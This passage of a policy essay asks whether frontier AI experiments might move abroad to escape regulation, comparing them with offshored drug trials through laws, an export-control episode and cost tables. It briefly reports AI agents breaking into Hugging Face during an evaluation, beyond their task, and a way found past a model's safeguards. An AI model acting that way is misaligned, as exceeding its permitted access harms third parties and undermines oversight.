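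Some chips do reach buyers without permission. Gomes describes a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Justice Department broke it up. At roughly $30,000 each, the shipments contained about 5,000 chips. Running at 40% of their top speed, these chips could repeat a training run the size of GPT-4's in about four months. A run five times larger, the size at which California's law begins to apply, would take more than a year and a half. Smuggling on this scale could supply a smaller laboratory, but that laboratory would struggle to reach the frontier unless its methods were much better than its rivals'.

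### Which rules apply, and when

The main rules that governments have already adopted differ in what brings a developer under them.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What brings a developer under it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | Offering a model in the EU, or probably using it there |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Training a very large model, with further duties on release |
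| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, due to take effect in January 2027 | Developing, releasing or running a very large model in New York |
| US Executive Order 14409 | In force, but developers take part voluntarily | Planning to release a model with advanced hacking abilities |
| US export controls | In force | Giving foreign countries or foreign nationals controlled technology |

Whether the EU's AI Act applies depends mostly on where a developer sells its models. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must follow the Act even if it trained the model in Texas. The strictest duties apply to models that could pose risks on a large scale, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

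The Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into use. It also exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. A Berlin laboratory that wanted to run a dangerous test on an unreleased model would therefore have little AI law to escape. (Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have promised to assess serious risks during development as well.)

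The law is less clear when a company uses a model internally but never sells it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that such use, if it happens in the EU, probably counts as putting a system into service for "own use". They also think a company that uses a model to speed up its commercial research can't rely on the exemption for science. Their reading is reasonable but untested. Even if it is right, European regulators would mainly see a general description of the company's safety procedures, because the detailed report on a model is due only when the company puts it on the market.

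California's SB 53 instead follows the developer. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Its definitions don't mention where the chips are, so a San Francisco company that trained a model in Abu Dhabi would probably still be covered. Large developers must write and publish a safety framework, which is partly enforceable because the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of the law, including a failure to follow the framework.

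SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Every three months, large developers must send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use. Kwon and Casper identify two weaknesses. The law requires a company to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" internally, but does not define the word. The state also receives summaries rather than test results and has no independent way to check them. If a model behaved alarmingly in a private test, the company could describe the result mildly, and the state would probably not find out unless an employee complained or the test caused an incident that the company had to report.

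New York's RAISE Act imposes nearly the same duties, and also requires large developers to register before they develop, release or run a frontier model in the state. The act covers only models with some connection to New York. A company could easily train its models elsewhere, but it would be very unlikely to give up its customers in New York City.

Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, had no comparable law when Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) wrote *From Turing to Tomorrow*, although the government elected in 2024 had promised one. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and exempt development work that doesn't involve offering such a service. An AI company can therefore find light rules for unreleased models without going to a poor country with an overworked regulator.

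### The federal framework and the bills in Congress

The United States has no general federal law on frontier models. In an order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump told officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence for developing or releasing a model.

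Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that nobody outside knew which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would prevent foreign safety institutes from testing those models.

Three proposals in Congress would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None was law as of 4 December 2026.

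- The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start after 18 months.

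Of the three, the SAFE AI Act would most clearly affect experiments before release. An earlier bill, from September 2025, would require developers to hand over code and weights on request and ban them from deploying a model without complying. But it defines deployment as letting a model out of the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper point out that the ban would therefore have no effect on a model that never left the company.

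The White House has also acted without Congress. A body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. No statute requires the audits, so the deadline's legal force is unclear.

Suppose a San Francisco company trains a model in Abu Dhabi and uses it only in California, to help its own researchers design the next one. It would still have to send California a quarterly summary of the risks. The EU's rules would not apply, nor would New York's, even after January, and the federal framework would matter little until the company planned a release. If the owners moved the whole business to Abu Dhabi and stopped operating in California, they would probably escape the quarterly summaries too. But they would have to persuade their researchers to move or hire new ones, and they would still need American chips.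 Moving only the experiment would gain the company almost nothing, because the rules it might want to avoid apply to its headquarters or its customers.

### When the place of training decides the case

Whether training an AI model infringes copyright can depend on where the training took place. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, in the English High Court, accusing it of copying millions of Getty's photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Under British law, that copying would infringe copyright only if it happened in Britain. Getty dropped the claim during the trial in June 2025 because it had no evidence that the copying took place there.

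Getty also argued that Stability had broken the law by bringing the finished model into Britain. The judge rejected this in November 2025 because the model did not store copies of the photographs, but she later let Getty appeal on this point. Getty did win a much narrower claim about its trademarks, which had appeared on some generated images. Under this judgment, a British company could offer British users a model trained abroad without a court deciding whether the training was lawful.

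There is no sign that Stability trained abroad to avoid British copyright law. It could have rented computing power there because plenty was available. The case does show how hard it is for an outsider to prove where training happened. An outsider can't tell from the weights, and the developer and its cloud provider hold the records. A law that depended on the place of training would therefore be difficult to enforce unless developers had to disclose it. The EU has tried to avoid this problem. Under the preamble to the AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU should respect its copyright rules wherever they trained them.

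### Threats to leave

AI companies have often warned that regulation would drive them or their staff away. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act (Reuters, cited in Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). He was talking about withdrawing ChatGPT from Europe, not moving laboratories, since OpenAI trained its models in the United States. Within days he said that the company had no plans to leave, and it signed the EU's code of practice in 2025.

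OpenAI made a similar argument in California in August 2024, when it wrote that a state bill, SB 1047, would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave. The governor vetoed the bill, so that prediction was never tested. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill, and OpenAI still has its headquarters in San Francisco.

There seems to be no public case of a leading developer moving frontier training or testing abroad to escape AI regulation. This is weaker evidence than it seems that developers won't do so, because the laws are new and mostly require companies to produce documents. Companies would have much more reason to leave if a government could forbid a training run. A company could also send a sensitive test abroad without anyone noticing, though it could hardly hide moving its headquarters.

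Companies have more often kept a product out of a market than moved their research. In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold its next image-capable model from the EU because European regulators were too unpredictable. One would expect this response to rules that apply when a product is sold. Europeans lose access to the product, but the research continues where it was.

Abiri disagrees with the companies, arguing that investment flows towards regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty. This may be true of some industries, but it doesn't easily explain why the United States built up most of the world's computing power before it had any law on frontier models in force. Capital, energy and existing companies probably explain more of that concentration than the law does, whether the law attracts investment or deters it.

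He also describes a different warning, which has become more common. In 2025 OpenAI told the US government that China's Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". On this argument, the danger is that American companies stay where they are and fall behind. A government that accepts this argument has a reason to loosen its rules even if no company threatens to move.

### How Washington made Anthropic withdraw two models

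On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an AI developer based in San Francisco, to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

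The government used export control law, which it had previously applied to AI mainly by restricting chip sales. This was the first time it had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California counts as exporting it to that person's country. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without the public consultation normally needed for a new regulation.

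The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could help someone build a working cyberweapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The law firm Steptoe reports that in one case the model also showed how to exploit a flaw. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, and it is impossible to judge who was right without the technical evidence.

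The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company was fighting the label in court. This makes it reasonable to suspect a political motive, but doesn't prove one.

About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let named partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Steptoe reports that Anthropic agreed in return to search for security flaws, report malicious use and coordinate future launches with the government.

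Next, in late June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and the government cleared a general release about two weeks later. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the voluntary framework is now voluntary in name only. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but its argument here is persuasive because OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that refused.

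The episode shows that a home government can quickly restrict a developer without a new AI law. Moving the servers abroad would probably not have protected Anthropic. Lutnick's letter easing the restrictions, quoted by Tech Policy Press, lifted the licence requirement for any "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" to the approved partners. Reexport means sending technology from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfer means passing it on within a foreign country.

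Nobody has tested the legal limits. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software that stays on the company's servers. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. Anthropic complied instead of asking a court to decide.

Rozenshtein also warns that controls on model weights could shut out foreign researchers, including some needed to fix the safety problems. A laboratory that could not employ them in California might eventually hire them abroad for separate work, so heavy-handed controls could push some research out of the country. No AI company is known to have moved work for this reason.

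The order also did little to restrict experiments inside Anthropic. It limited who could use the two models, but the company's American employees could still legally test them and train their successors.

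## How far the comparison between drug trials and frontier AI holds

Drug trials moved abroad on a large scale within about a decade, so it is only mildly reassuring that no AI developer seems to have moved a frontier experiment abroad to escape regulation so far. The argument that AI will follow drug trials has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Review costs time and money.
2. Some places review the work less strictly than others.
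3. Companies can move the work to those places.
4. They can use the results at home.
5. So some of the work will move.

A company will move only if it gains more from lighter review than it loses by moving, so the conclusion doesn't follow from these premises alone. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether the gains would exceed the losses.

### Testing the premises

In drug development, delay is expensive mainly because the drug goes on sale later. *Quantifying the Value of a Day of Delay in Drug Development* (Smith, DiMasi and Getz, 2025) divided the sales of 645 drugs by their days on the market and found that an average day of sales was worth about $800,000. An article in *Applied Clinical Trials* about the same research gives $500,000. Running a phase I trial, the earliest kind, costs only $7,829 a day.

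The other premises also hold for drug trials, although lower costs and the supply of patients explain much of the move abroad. But sponsors can't always use the results at home. Bollyky notes that the FDA's panel of cancer drug advisers rejected an application that relied on data from China alone.

The first premise is the weakest for frontier AI. The American laws now in force mostly require companies to produce documents, which hardly delays a training run. Stricter review can cause substantial delay. Abiri reports that Baidu had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months while Chinese regulators completed a security assessment. But that review came before public launch, not before training, and most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks.

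Review of AI differs between places, even within the United States, where California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Tests are easy to move abroad because a company can copy a model to another continent in minutes. Frontier training runs are harder to move because only a few countries have enough chips. Results are easier to bring home in AI than in drug development, since an AI experiment produces files and findings that a company can usually start using at home without anyone's approval.

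### Five points of comparison

| | Drug trials | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What a company saves by moving | Months of work, and half to two thirds of the cost of an early trial | Little under present laws |
| How easily the inputs move | The host country needs patients, doctors and hospitals | Models move easily, but large training runs need scarce chips and power |
| Who bears the risk | Mainly participants in the host country | Possibly people in any country |
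| Whether the home market must accept the result | Yes, before the drug goes on sale | No, if the company uses the model internally |
| When the home authority finds out | When the sponsor submits the data, if it ever does | From periodic summaries, an incident report or the model's release |

The difference in market approval matters most. A drug that no regulator approves earns almost nothing, so the threat of refusal gives the FDA some influence over trials it never reviewed. An AI model can be valuable to its developer even if it is never released. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's code. Companies also use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request, including ones that a released model would refuse. A government could ban the release of a model that a company had tested recklessly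 abroad, but the company could still use that model to build its next one.

The risks also fall on different people. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the attack as unrelated to the task the agents had been given. If a similar experiment ran in Abu Dhabi, people in Ohio could be in as much danger as people living next to the data centre. A home government therefore has a selfish reason to control AI experiments abroad that it mostly lacks for drug trials. The host government's permission also counts for less, because that government can't accept a risk on behalf of people in other countries.

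"Ethics dumping" is an awkward term for moving a dangerous AI test abroad. The TRUST criteria would not cover the United Arab Emirates, because it is a high-income country, and critics might object that the test endangered people everywhere rather than that it exploited a poorer country.

Regulators also learn late about AI experiments run at home. Kwon and Casper note that drug companies must give the FDA detailed protocols and results before and during testing. Besides its quarterly summaries, an AI company in San Francisco must report a critical safety incident to California within 15 days. From January, New York will require a report within 72 hours. Both states require a report within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Either state could learn of a dangerous test only after it had gone wrong. An American AI company therefore has much less advance review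 to escape than an American drug company does.

### When does moving pay?

Moving pays if

D × V > C + L

where D is the number of days saved, V is the value of a day, C is the cost of moving, and L is the expected loss from worse access to the home market. Any savings on running costs reduce C.

Published figures cover only some of these quantities. For drug trials, the table below uses the middle of Bollyky's ranges for the speed and cost of early trials in China. For AI, the delay that Amodei announced in November 2026 is a useful sample length. Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No regulator required this, but a compulsory review could take as long. MarketWatch's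 *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.95 billion, or about $184 million a day.

The table presents three cases. In the last, a hypothetical law requires a six-week review of dangerous tests but covers only tests in the United States.

| | A drug trial moves to China | A whole AI company moves abroad | One AI test moves abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
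| Days saved | 405 (assumes a 540-day American trial and a Chinese one four times as fast) | 42 (assumes the move avoids the whole delay) | 42 (same assumption) |
| Value of a day | $80,000 (assumes a 10% chance that the drug reaches the market) | $18.4 million (assumes a day's delay costs 10% of daily revenue) | $18.4 million (same assumption) |
| Value of the time saved | $32.4 million | $774 million | $774 million |
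| Lower running costs | $3.5 million (assumes a $6 million American trial) | None (assumed) | None (assumed) |
| Cost of moving | $2 million (assumed) | $10 billion (assumed) | $5 million (assumed) |
| Expected further losses | $9.8 million (assumes a 20% chance of having to repeat the trial in the United States) | $6.7 billion (assumes the loss of 10% of a year's sales) | $100 million (assumes a 1% chance that thieves steal a model worth $10 billion) |
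| Result | Gain of about $24 million | Loss of about $16 billion | Gain of about $669 million |

If a day of sales is worth only $500,000, the gain from moving the drug trial falls to about $15 million. Both estimates overstate the gain because they treat sales as profit and don't discount them for the years before they arrive. Most of the gain comes from faster recruitment and other advantages unrelated to lax review. If lighter review were the only benefit, it would have to save about 148 days to cover the cost of moving and the risk of rejection. Avoiding the FDA's 30-day wait and three months of animal tests would not save that much time, so on these assumptions, moving a trial only to avoid review often doesn't pay.

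The result for a whole AI company depends heavily on the value assigned to a day of delay. Anthropic kept selling its existing models and continued its other research, so valuing a day's delay at 10% of revenue may be reasonable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This estimate concerns capabilities rather than revenue, but it suggests that delaying one training run costs a company far less than closing for six weeks would.

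If each day of delay cost a full day's revenue, a six-week delay would cost $7.7 billion, still less than half the assumed cost of leaving. But a company pays most of the cost of moving once, while it may face a review for every new model. At that rate, the move would pay for itself by the third review, or by the 22nd if each day of delay cost only 10% of a day's revenue.

Competition also affects how much each day of delay matters. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company could lose its lead if it were the only one that had to wait six weeks. If its American rivals had to wait too, none of them would gain on the others.

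The calculation for a single test depends much less on the assumptions, since the gain would remain positive even if the time were worth only a sixth as much. A law that covered only tests in the United States would therefore be very easy to avoid, which is a good reason to apply it to the developer wherever the test takes place. The company would then save no review time by sending the model to Abu Dhabi.

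### The case that AI would move more easily

An AI test needs no patients, so a company can send a model abroad without a local hospital's help or a health ministry's approval. Guinea-Bissau could stop the hepatitis B vaccine trial because the trial depended on the country's babies and clinics. If a company rents servers abroad for a week, the host government may never know what the company tested, and there are no participants who could complain to a journalist.

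An AI company in San Francisco can also apply the results of a foreign test the same afternoon, while a sponsor that tests a drug in Shanghai still has years of trials and an FDA application ahead. With rivals only months behind, a manager might be tempted to avoid even a short review.

Gomes notes that buyers already get around American chip controls by smuggling chips, using cloud services and using larger numbers of weaker chips. He argues that strict limits can push activity to places where nobody can audit it. His evidence is relevant, but those buyers could not legally get the best chips at home, whereas a leading American developer already has them and would give up a lot by leaving.

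### The case that it would not

A drug company can run a trial in China without moving its headquarters, staff or other drugs. An AI company could not escape laws based on where it operates by moving only its experiments, and even if it moved everything, it would still depend on American chips.

Existing contracts would make moving abroad harder. Anthropic had $895.4 billion of computing commitments, according to its stock market filing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It couldn't easily abandon its suppliers, but the contracts would matter less if those suppliers could provide the same computing power abroad.

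The home government can also punish an AI company much faster than a drug sponsor. The FDA may wait years for a foreign trial's data before it can reject them, but the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic took effect within hours. A developer that moved a dangerous experiment abroad could lose access to its most important customers while the experiment was still running.

Whole companies and large training runs are probably less likely to move abroad than tests of finished models. But the case for moving tests depends on home laws not applying abroad, and most of the AI laws passed so far apply wherever a test takes place. Small developers are harder to predict, because they have less to lose by moving and better training methods could let them reach the frontier with fewer chips.

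### Relocation as a lobbying argument

A company can benefit from threatening to leave even if it doesn't intend to, because a government that believes the threat may weaken its rules. Abiri argues that AI companies exaggerate the cost of regulation for a similar reason. In an April 2025 submission to the British government on copyright, OpenAI wrote that companies decide where to train models based on "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance". That is probably true, but the statement lists the small cost of compliance alongside the much larger cost of infrastructure.

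Surveys of founders are not much better evidence. Abiri cites one by Tech Nation, a British industry group, in which 43% of founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters out of Britain. Founders can say this without planning to move, and in its evidence the group also complained about a shortage of capital and skilled staff. Abiri also cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's lag in technology mainly to weak capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets rather than to its digital regulation.

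The companies' own proposals also weaken the threat of relocation. In July 2026 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each published a plan for regulating AI. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three supported independent testing and a US-led body. Executives who ask for independent testing are unlikely to move their companies to avoid it, though they may still object to the details or prefer rules that smaller rivals would find harder to meet.

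Abiri goes too far when he suggests that good regulation usually speeds companies up. One of his examples is a British scheme that let financial firms test products under supervision. Firms that completed it successfully received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but they may well have been stronger to begin with.

A warning that regulation will drive research abroad can be true even if it is useful to lobbyists. Drug companies complained about India's rules in 2013, and some of the trials that disappeared probably did move to other countries. But Abiri's suspicion seems justified for the AI laws now in force, because complying with them costs far less than relocating. Governments should take the warnings more seriously if they plan to delay every new model for months, especially if foreign rivals would face no delay.

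### Which remedies carry over

Research funders have little power over frontier AI. The EU can withhold a grant from a university in Lisbon, but Anthropic received almost $17 billion in revenue in three months. As customers, governments could refuse to buy models from any developer that had run experiments abroad that were illegal at home, though this would work only on companies that wanted government contracts.

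A rule that allows an experiment abroad only if it would be permitted at home would suit AI better than medicine in one respect. A drug trial sometimes deserves an exception because a disease is common in the host country and rare at home. There is seldom a comparable reason to let a company run an AI experiment in Abu Dhabi that would be too dangerous in California, since the model is the same and the harm could spread from either place. For now, the rule would achieve little because home countries forbid so few AI experiments. It would be useful if Congress let a regulator block internal training, as Amodei proposes.

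Britain may go further and claim powers over developers based elsewhere. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government proposed a clause that would let it inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Such powers would be hard to enforce against a company with no staff, property or customers in Britain.

Inspection carries over well if the inspectors have access to the company's work as well as its buildings. Amodei wants every frontier developer to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, an arrangement he compares to the supervisors who work inside some banks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Unlike most FDA inspectors, these evaluators could examine plans before an experiment started. Their access would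 have to include rented servers abroad, or a company could hide its riskiest tests there. Gomes suggests that future chips could record large training runs, which would make concealment harder, but many existing chips can't do this.

Inspections also need funding. Bollyky proposes charging drug companies a fee to pay for more inspections of trial sites abroad, and notes that a similar fee for foreign drug factories helped uncover breaches of manufacturing standards. A government could charge frontier developers in the same way and assign the evaluators itself, so that no evaluator depended on one company for work.

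Liability need not depend on where the servers are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI regulations. Both also think liability isn't enough by itself. The Kano families waited almost ten years for a settlement in the American courts, and a serious AI failure could cause more damage than its developer could pay for. Since the Supreme Court's *Cisco* ruling, foreign victims would also have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

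Stronger ethics committees in host countries would help with AI trials on patients, like the one in Nairobi, but not with most frontier tests, which have no participants for a committee to protect. Host governments could instead require data centres to report large training runs. Because few countries can host these runs, an agreement among them is more realistic than one covering every country that hosts drug trials. But a government competing for data centres has a reason to scrutinise them lightly.

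Faster review at home would reduce the incentive to move experiments abroad, and it would not require lower standards. Bollyky recommends learning from Norway, where a national service gives drug companies a single point of contact for hospitals, trial centres and ethics committees. An AI regulator could similarly require only one application and set a firm deadline for its decision.

But some AI rules are meant to cause delay, so a regulator can't shorten the delay without weakening the rule. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Researchers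 could carry on with the previous AI model during the wait, which limited the delay.

The best way to stop companies from leaving to avoid a compulsory wait is to make their rivals wait too. Amodei wants democratic countries to coordinate first and then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Lifland thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary, because he believes making AI safe will require many years of slower progress, much longer than America's lead. Without an agreement, frontier research could shift to China even if no American company moved, much as China's share of drug trials grew mainly because it added trials of its own.
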